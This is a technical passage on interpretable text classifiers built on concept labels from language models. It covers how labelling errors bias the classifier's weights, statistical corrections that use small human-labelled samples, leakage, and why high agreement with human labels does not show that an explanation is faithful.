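Suppose that praise for the food adds one star to a rating and praise for the ambiance adds nothing. Reviewers praise each in half the reviews, and 75% of reviews praise both or neither. People label the ambiance perfectly, and a model labels the food with 90% sensitivity and specificity. A linear classifier trained on these labels gives food a weight of about 0.71 and ambiance a weight of about 0.21. Ambiance gets weight because, when the model misses praise for the food, praise for the ambiance is evidence that the review praised the food too. Anyone who reads the weights would wrongly conclude that ambiance affects the rating.

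Labeling errors may have changed the classifier in CHiLL, the system for clinical notes. McInerney and colleagues used Flan-T5's labels for ten common diagnoses to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the billing codes for the same diagnoses. Coronary atherosclerosis, a narrowing of the heart's arteries, was among the top predictors with the model's labels but not with the codes. McInerney and colleagues say it makes no sense as a top predictor and suspect that faulty labels are the reason.

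AUROC was similar with the billing codes (0.645) and the model's graded scores (0.626), and the 95% intervals (about ±0.02) overlapped. It was lower with yes/no labels (0.603). A developer who looked only at AUROC could easily have kept the classifier without noticing that it explained readmissions differently.

The change has several possible causes. Flan-T5 may have said "yes" to coronary atherosclerosis for patients with other heart problems. It may also have mislabelled a related diagnosis, which would have moved the weight as in the food and ambiance example. The billing codes also contain errors, so their weights aren't a perfect standard. Finally, the classifier with the model's labels had two extra inputs, whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening, and adding inputs can change all the other weights. A doctor's labels for a few hundred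 of the same notes could help separate these explanations.

Odd weights can also come from how people wrote the texts, and perfect concept labels would not correct those weights. In CHiLL's classifier for chest x-ray reports, one sign of a collapsed lung counted against atelectasis, a loss of air in part of the lung. Medically it should count in favour, because a collapsed lung can cause atelectasis. McInerney and colleagues speculate that radiologists who find something as urgent as a collapsed lung often don't report the atelectasis as well.

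### Correcting weights with a human-labelled sample

Labelling every text by hand is expensive, and a small human-labelled sample alone gives imprecise estimates. Several methods therefore combine human labels with a model's. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, develop one that suits concept bottlenecks, because it corrects regressions in which the predictors contain errors. It is called Predict-Then-Debias, and its basic form is

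corrected weight = *w*(model labels, large set) + [*w*(human labels, sample) − *w*(model labels, sample)]

In an invented example, a model labels 10,000 reviews, and the weight for food comes out at 0.40. People and the model then both label another 500 randomly chosen reviews. In this sample, the weight is 0.85 with the human labels and 0.45 with the model's, so the model's labels lowered it by 0.40. Adding this difference to the original weight of 0.40 gives a corrected weight of 0.80.

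The result is usually more precise than the 0.85 from the human labels alone. Both estimates in the brackets come from the same 500 reviews, so if the sample contains unusually generous reviewers, both rise and the difference hardly changes. If the human-only estimate has a standard error of 0.10 and the difference has one of 0.06, the correction adds as much precision as almost tripling the number of human labels. When the model's labels are poor, the difference is noisy. Kluger and colleagues therefore add a tuning factor that gives the model's labels less influence. With large samples, the resulting confidence intervals are valid however bad the model is.

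They tried the method on real data about house prices, where computer vision had estimated night-time light and road density from satellite images. They repeated the analysis 10,000 times using 40,000 observations, 1,500 of them with accurate measurements. The uncorrected estimates were consistently too high. The estimates from the accurate data alone were right on average but varied so much that some were further off than the uncorrected ones. The corrected estimates were approximately right on average and varied less.

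Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, deal with the reverse case, in which the model's label is the outcome. A researcher might ask, for example, whether complaints about service are more common in some cities than in others. Their method, design-based supervised learning, first trains a predictor *g* that estimates the human label from the model's label and other information. It then replaces each label with

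*Ỹ* = *g* + (*R* / π) × (*Y* − *g*)

*Y* is the human label, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would pick the text for human labelling. Texts without a human label keep the prediction *g*. For the others, the method scales up the prediction's error, because each of them represents many texts that nobody checked.

In one simulation, the model's labels were 90% accurate, but the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Egami and colleagues also used labels from Flan-UL2, an open model, to estimate how common each category was in 17 collections of texts. For misinformation, the labels were 77.6% accurate and the estimated share was off by 9 percentage points. Adding 100 human labels through design-based supervised learning removed the bias. The typical error was then 4.3 points, compared with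 5.0 for the human labels alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from the human labels, and the model added a little precision, though a better model should add more.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a similar correction for linear regression with a predicted outcome. The method estimates the coefficients from the model's predictions and subtracts the error measured in the labelled sample. Kluger and colleagues warn that a later version of the method can fail when the predictions are inputs to the regression, as concept scores are.

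Keeping the model's probabilities may make such corrections more efficient. *Beyond Hard Labels* found that it can matter whether researchers use the full set of probabilities or only the most likely label.

### What the corrections assume

The human-labelled texts must be a random sample in which every text had a known, nonzero chance of being picked. The chances can differ between texts if the analysis weights the texts to account for this. If people check only the texts that the model labelled with low confidence, they can't find its high-confidence mistakes, and the correction doesn't cover them.

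A simple random sample contains few examples of a rare concept, so the design of the sample is especially important for these concepts. Farahat recommends sampling both marked and unmarked texts within groups of similar records, and concentrating on the groups where missed cases are most likely. In the LinkedIn study, this kind of check raised the estimated pay advantage of remote jobs from roughly 9% to 15% (0.086 to about 0.14 on the logarithmic scale). A few missed cases had a large influence because one checked posting could represent 300 others.

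The human labels must also be accurate, because the correction does not remove errors that annotators share with the model or copy from it. Guidelines and expert review therefore matter more for this small sample than for labels used only to train a classifier.

Finally, the sample has to come from the same collection as the texts being studied. A correction based on restaurant reviews from 2026 may not hold for hotel reviews or for restaurant reviews from 2027. A new version of the model also needs a new correction, because its errors may be different.

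Stolwijk and colleagues say that these methods work only for small to medium-sized samples. The formulas support the milder conclusion that the correction still works on large collections, but the number of human labels limits its precision. In the example with 500 human-labelled reviews, suppose the estimate from the other 10,000 has a standard error of 0.01. The standard error of the corrected weight is then √(0.01² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.061. Having the model label a million more reviews would reduce it only to 0.060.

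Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) likewise conclude in *Large Language Models* that when economists use a model to measure a concept for later analysis, the model's output alone isn't enough for valid estimates.

### Corrected estimates and individual labels

None of these corrections repairs the label of a single review. Design-based supervised learning makes this easy to see. If a researcher picks 100 of 10,000 reviews at random, π is 0.01. For a review with a prediction of 0.9 that a person labels "no complaint" (0), the replacement value is

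0.9 + (1 / 0.01) × (0 − 0.9) = −89.1

The value −89.1 is meaningless as a label for that review. The values are useful only when averaged over many reviews, where the large positive and negative corrections balance out.

Replacing a classifier's weights with corrected ones can make its predictions worse. In the rare-concept example, the true effect of a complaint is −1 star, but only 32% of the marked reviews contain one. A classifier that subtracts a full star from every marked review will rate them about 0.68 stars too low on average. Researchers need the corrected weight to learn how complaints relate to ratings, but if the classifier must keep using the model's labels, it should keep the weight it learned from them.

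### Attaching uncertainty to concept labels

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* instead quantifies how reliable the labels are while building an image classifier. A language model lists concepts for each category, such as the features of a goldfish, and an object detector searches each image for them and outputs a confidence score. The method keeps a concept only if the confidence is above a threshold.

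It chooses the threshold with conformal prediction, a technique that uses a separate set of examples to control the average error on new ones. The researcher sets a permitted loss α, and the method looks for the strictest threshold at which the average loss on *N* calibration examples is at most

α − (1 − α) / *N*

For a permitted loss of 0.10 and 500 calibration examples, this limit is 0.0982, slightly lower in case those examples were unusually easy. The method also creates more training images for concepts that rarely pass the threshold, so that the classifier doesn't ignore them.

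The method's guarantee covers only three losses, which measure whether the chosen concepts fit the image's category better than other categories, cover the category's full list of concepts, and avoid repetition. None of these losses compares concept labels with human ones, so the method doesn't limit the share of wrong labels. The tests used three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB), and the method's benefit for text has not been shown.

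Researchers could adapt the idea to reviews by calibrating with human concept labels and defining the loss as the share of accepted labels that are wrong. The calibration reviews and the new ones would have to be exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. The guarantee would still apply only on average. If 90% of the accepted labels are for common concepts and 5% of those are wrong, an overall error rate of 10% allows 55% of the labels for rare concepts to be wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each concept would prevent this, but each threshold would need its own human-labelled examples, and individual labels could still be wrong.

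## Is high agreement enough to call an explanation faithful?

Researchers who work on concept bottlenecks often infer interpretability directly from agreement. Ludan and colleagues write in their abstract that GPT-4's concept labels align well with human judgements, "suggesting that the predictions made by [Text Bottleneck Models] are interpretable". Tan and colleagues measure interpretability by the accuracy of the concept predictions. Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers how well a concept fits the texts that activate it most, and call the result "Activation Faithfulness". They also asked which of two explanations is better, and call that result "Contribution Faithfulness".

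Both of these ratings measure plausibility as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew how the model reached its answer wouldn't need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights indicate a right answer, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system reached it.

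People in agreement studies do not judge whether an explanation is faithful. The students who checked GPT-4's labels, for example, answered questions about a review and never saw an explanation. Their answers are evidence about what a concept score measures, which is only part of what makes an explanation faithful.

### Three claims in one explanation

The explanation "four stars, because the review praises the service" makes three separate claims.

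| Claim | How it could be false | Does agreement help to check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The final layer used the service score | The prediction also depends on something outside the concept scores | No, the design of the classifier settles it |
| The service score measures praise for the service | The score partly measures the food or the overall mood | Yes |
| The model annotator gave the score because of what the review says about the service | It went by the overall mood and happened to be right | Very little |

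In a Text Bottleneck Model, the final layer receives only the concept scores, so its predictions must be based on them. With the illustrative service weight of 0.49, changing the service score from −1 to +1 raises the predicted rating by 0.98 stars, regardless of the review's text and even if every label is wrong.

Some classifiers with a concept layer use more than the concepts to make a prediction. Yu and Zhao's final predictor also takes the text as input. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes hybrid models that feed unnamed numbers into the final layer alongside the concept scores. For these classifiers, an explanation that lists only the concepts leaves out part of what produced the prediction.

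If careful readers and the model give the same labels to a wide range of reviews, the service score probably does measure praise for the service. Some individual scores may still have nothing to do with the concept. When GPT-4's output was not in the required format, Ludan and colleagues' program entered a 0, the same score as for "uncertain".

We learn much less from agreement about why the annotator gave a label. An annotator who noticed the waiter would label service "positive" in "A wonderful evening, and the waiter was charming", but so would one who stopped reading after "wonderful evening". GPT-4 copies out relevant snippets and reasons about them before it answers, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a written justification can be convincing without being faithful. They describe a more direct check called erasure, in which someone removes the supposedly important words and sees whether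 the answer changes. If GPT-4 still reports a "wide variety" of dishes after someone deletes the snippets about the menu, those snippets were not necessary for its answer.

The annotator's reasons matter even when most of its labels are right, because they determine which labels it gets wrong.

### How 95% agreement can hide a false weight

Suppose half of 1,000 restaurant reviews mention parking, half give a good rating, and the two are unrelated. A model annotator correctly labels 900 of the reviews by checking for mentions of parking. For the other 100, chosen at random, it answers "yes" if the rating is good and "no" if it is bad. These answers are right half the time, so 50 labels are wrong.

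| Mentions parking | Good rating | Reviews | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| No | Yes | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| No | No | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Agreement is 95% and chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 0.90, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. But 55% of the reviews labelled "yes" have a good rating (275 of 500), compared with 45% of those labelled "no" (225 of 500). This difference comes entirely from the 50 wrong labels, and a classifier trained on these labels learns that mentioning parking makes a good rating 10 percentage points more likely.

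If the annotator copies the outcome in a share *q* of the texts, then under the same conditions

κ = 1 − *q*

false difference = *q*

A κ of 0.80 could therefore hide a false difference of 20 percentage points.

Fifty errors unrelated to the rating would not have caused this harm, because such errors shrink a weight towards zero and this weight should be zero anyway. Egami and colleagues state a similar condition for studies in which the model's label is the outcome. The errors must be random and average out to zero whatever the values of the other variables, which they say "is rarely the case in practice".

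In CB-LLM, the classifier's training labels depend on the outcome by design, because the correction step zeroes the scores of concepts that ChatGPT proposed for other categories. The step raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, and by about 3.6 percentage points on average over four datasets. Sun and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the step corrects inaccurate scores. Some of the gain may instead come from building the right answer into the scores, and we can't tell from accuracy alone how much each contributes.

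The crowdworkers' ratings can't do so either. Workers rated how well concepts fitted their texts, giving the corrected version an average of 4.12 out of 5 and the baseline 2.75. But they saw only the texts that activated each concept most. For "delicious food", these would probably be positive reviews that praise the food. Negative reviews that praise the food, where the correction does damage, would be unlikely to appear.

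Errors like those in the parking example are easy to find with enough human labels. The annotator matches people on all 500 reviews where the human parking label and the rating are both "yes" or both "no", but on only 90% of the other 500. Every wrong label also agrees with the rating, whereas only about half would if the errors were unrelated to it. However, a sample of 100 reviews would contain only about five errors, and five errors unrelated to the rating would still all agree with it about 3% of the time.

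### Scores that carry more than the labels

Researchers often check yes/no labels even though the final layer reads probabilities. Take another concept that is unrelated to the rating, such as whether a review mentions the dessert, and suppose a model gives these probabilities of "yes":

| | Good rating | Bad rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions dessert | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Doesn't mention dessert | 0.40 | 0.05 |

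With a cutoff of 0.5, every label is right and κ is 1. But the probability averages 0.675 for reviews with good ratings and 0.325 for reviews with bad ones. If all four groups are the same size, a linear layer trained on the probabilities predicts an 87% chance of a good rating when the probability is 0.95 and 13% when it is 0.05. The same layer trained on the labels would predict 50% for every review.

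*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls this task leakage and defines it as

*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The condition means that the predicted concept *Ĉ* reveals more about the outcome *Y* than the true concept *C* does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses the difference between the two sides as a leakage score for each concept.

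Some of the extra information in a model's probabilities can belong to the concept. If the concept is praise for the service, a higher probability may reflect stronger praise, which a yes/no label doesn't record. CHiLL's graded scores predicted better than its yes/no answers on all four tasks, but the gain could have come from the strength of each finding or from information outside the concept. Comparing the model's probabilities with people's ratings of each finding's strength would help to separate the two.

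In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured leakage in image classifiers. One classifier learned its concepts from correct labels for computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. It predicted the concepts with a nearly perfect average AUROC of 0.99, yet its leakage was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another learned from labels that LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, gave to photographs of celebrities. Those labels had a precision of 69% and a recall of 67% against human labels. The classifier still predicted the celebrities' gender with an F1 of 0.95, but its leakage was 0.99. Evidently, a classifier can predict well from concepts that don't match their names.

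Low leakage doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model for images. One of them, ECBM, had almost no leakage because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain the prediction.

### Joint training

Tan and colleagues' classifier, C3M, can develop the same problem during training. A small network learns the concepts and the rating together by minimizing

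total loss = rating loss + γ × concept loss

Their best value for γ was 0.5, which gives the concept loss half the weight of the rating loss. If giving every enthusiastic review a higher service score reduces the rating loss by more than it adds to the weighted concept loss, training will raise that score, even for reviews that don't mention the service. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of bird photographs, describes this mechanism, in which the error in the final answer feeds back into the concept predictor and can push its scores towards whatever separates the classes.

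Checking ChatGPT's training labels would not reveal the change, and comparing the small network's own labels with human ones may not either. With RoBERTa as the small network, C3M's basic version matched 96.1% of the human concept labels on CEBaB. But the final layer uses the continuous activations behind the network's labels, and these can shift considerably before a label changes from "positive" to "unknown".

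*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise. The concept predictor learns only from the concept labels and is frozen before the final layer is trained, so the rating can't influence the concepts directly. The predictor still learns any errors in the labels, including errors that depend on the rating.

Joint training doesn't always make concepts worse. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, it produced more accurate concept labels and better predictions than the alternatives. They explain that it makes the concept activations "better aligned with the task labels". That alignment may well help accuracy, but it could also cause a concept to drift from its meaning.

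### Reviews that decide predictions

A random sample shows how often the annotator is right on a typical text, but a mistake there may not change the prediction. In the lobster review, mislabelling the noise left the prediction at four stars, but mislabelling the service as "positive" would raise it from 3.90 to 4.88, which rounds to five.

Suppose one concept's label decides the predicted rating in 100 of 1,000 reviews. If the annotator labels that concept correctly in 95% of the other 900 reviews but in only 60% of these 100, its overall agreement is 91.5%. But it is wrong in 40 of the 100 reviews where the label decides the rating.

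Reviews in which one label decides the prediction could well be harder to label than average, since many will contain both praise and complaints. Models match people less well on texts that divide people, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models also disagree more with one another on such texts. Researchers could therefore use several models to find texts where models are likely to differ from people before paying for human labels. Whether these texts also decide predictions depends on the classifier. If the final layer is linear, a short program can list every review in which changing one label would change the prediction, and people can then label a sample of those reviews as well as a random sample.

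Sun and colleagues came close to doing this. They removed the concept "overpriced" from a classifier for Yelp reviews, and 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Another language model then checked whether these reviews complained about the price, and found strong support in 2,162 of them (79%). So the name fits most of the reviews where the concept decided the prediction. For the other 564, "negative, because overpriced" may have been a wrong explanation, or the second model may have missed the complaint. A few hundred human labels would show how often each happened.

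### A faithful explanation with the wrong name

An explanation can also be mostly faithful when agreement is low. For example, GPT-4 labelled the concept "Fact Checking" in the Fake News articles without any outside sources. If its answers depended on whether an article gives exact names, dates and amounts, a student who took the question literally would often answer "uncertain" and so disagree with GPT-4.

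The final layer would still have used the score, and GPT-4 would have had a consistent reason for giving it. The same scores might match human labels very well if the concept were named "gives specific details". Only the name would be wrong, but that is a serious fault because someone who reads "real, because of fact checking" may conclude that somebody verified the article.

Researchers can test this by renaming the concept and asking people to label texts under the new name. They need new texts for the final check, because someone who tries twenty names on the same fifty articles will probably find one that fits by luck. If no name fits, the score may be mostly noise, or it may mix several properties that don't belong under one name.

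### What agreement can rule out

High agreement is still useful because it limits how misleading a concept can be. In the parking example, errors in 5% of the labels could have produced a false difference of at most about 10 percentage points, even if every error had leaned towards the rating. With errors in 1% of the labels, the limit would be about 2 points.

The limit is much looser for rare concepts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reviews mention food poisoning and half of all reviews have a good rating. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the concept is again unrelated to the rating. The model marks all 20, along with 20 others that all have a good rating. Agreement is 98%, but 30 of the 40 marked reviews have a good rating (75%), compared with 470 of the 960 unmarked ones (49%), a false difference of 26 points.

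The strength of agreement as evidence also depends on the texts. CEBaB's editors changed one concept at a time, so many of its reviews praise one thing and criticize another. An annotator that labeled every concept by the review's overall sentiment would make many mistakes on them. Agreement of 95% on these reviews is better evidence that the model judged each concept separately than 95% on reviews that are entirely positive or entirely negative.

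Large disagreement can refute an explanation, provided that the people understood the question and mostly agreed with one another. Suppose people find a complaint about noise in only a third of the reviews that the model marks for it. Then "because it complains about the noise" is false for the other two thirds, however transparent the final layer's calculation is. In the "Fact Checking" example, disagreement would show that the name is wrong, but it wouldn't show an error in the arithmetic.

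Model and human labels can agree closely even when the explanation is almost uninformative. Ludan and colleagues judged that about 15% of GPT-4's concepts leaked the answer, meaning that they directly performed the classifier's task. An explanation such as "four stars, because the overall restaurant quality is high" could pass every test of agreement and still only restate the prediction. The two most accurate of their CEBaB classifiers used such concepts, so choosing by accuracy would have favoured the least informative explanations.

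Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be faithful in every case, and they propose judging how faithful a method is separately for different tasks and kinds of input. For a concept bottleneck, that could mean trusting explanations that mention food but not those that mention noise, or trusting explanations for clearly positive or negative reviews but not for mixed ones.

### Replacing the model's labels with human ones

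The most useful next step is to put human labels into the classifier in place of the model's and see what changes. There are two ways to do this:

- Keep the final layer as it is, enter the human labels for a sample of texts, and count how many predictions change. This measures how much the labelling errors matter for individual predictions.
- Train the final layer again on the human labels and compare the weights with those it learned from the model's labels on the same texts. This measures how far the errors have changed what the classifier seems to have learned.

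Both counts need a human baseline, because replacing one careful person's labels with another's would also change some predictions. If replacing the model's labels with a person's changes 9% of predictions, and replacing that person's labels with a second person's changes 8%, the model is doing about as well as another person would. If the figures are 20% and 8%, the model is doing worse. Replacing the labels for one concept at a time shows which concepts account for the difference.

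In the parking example, retraining on human labels reduces the false 10-point difference to zero. Suppose instead that the final layer stays the same, the classifier predicts a good rating whenever parking is marked, and only the labels are replaced with human ones. Then 50 predictions change, and accuracy falls from 55% to 50%, because each of the 50 wrong labels had produced a correct prediction.

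A drop in accuracy after someone enters correct labels is therefore a warning sign. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how far a classifier's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, which is 5 points here. It also notes that human corrections may make a leaking model less accurate.

Tan and colleagues give a small example of replacing labels in C3M. A reviewer liked a Las Vegas bakery but warned of a huge line around lunchtime on weekends. ChatGPT, the small network and a person each labeled the wait differently. The labels for the other concepts, such as food and price, were the same each time.

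| Source of the labels | Waiting time | Waiting area | Predicted stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | unknown | unknown | 5 |
| Network corrected with ChatGPT's labels | negative | positive | 4 |
| Network corrected with a person's labels | negative | unknown | 4 |

The review's rating in the data was four stars. ChatGPT's mistake about the waiting area did not change the prediction, which was four stars with either ChatGPT's label or the person's. The two agreed on waiting time, the label that mattered.

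If the person's label is correct, the small network was right about the waiting area. Tan and colleagues still count it as one of the network's two errors, because they compared the network with ChatGPT. An encoder scores lower in such a comparison when it corrects its teacher's mistakes.

One review can't show how often ChatGPT's mistakes change a prediction. Tan and colleagues also tested a larger set of reviews and found that accuracy rose substantially as they corrected more concepts, while random replacements lowered it. This is some evidence that the scores affect predictions in the direction their names suggest. However, most of the labels they treated as correct came from ChatGPT, which had read the whole review. If its labels lean towards the review's verdict, that bias would also raise accuracy when the labels were used as corrections. Repeating the test with labels from people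 who had not seen the star ratings would avoid much of this problem.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, made a similar swap on a much larger scale. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets and formed 2,361 hypotheses, such as that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each one, they ran the same regression with human labels and with labels from 18 language models, then checked whether the conclusion changed.

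Conclusions drawn from the best models' labels were wrong about 31% of the time, and those from the smallest models' labels about half the time, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect in the human data. Even when the conclusion was right, the estimated size of the effect was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. Agreement between model and human labels accounted for only 8% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion that the researchers could explain.

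These results don't translate directly into error rates for concept bottlenecks, because the label was the outcome of each regression, whereas a concept score is an input. Many of the changed conclusions also came from results close to the threshold for statistical significance, where changing a few labels is enough to change the conclusion. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are much less capable than those of late 2026. But the study shows that close agreement on labels doesn't guarantee the same conclusions, and that researchers can measure the difference directly.

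Two other kinds of test provide evidence that label replacement can't. Researchers can use counterfactual edits, like those in CEBaB, to check whether the edited concept's score changes while the others stay the same. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining an image classifier on concept labels shuffled at random between images. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the concepts' meaning.
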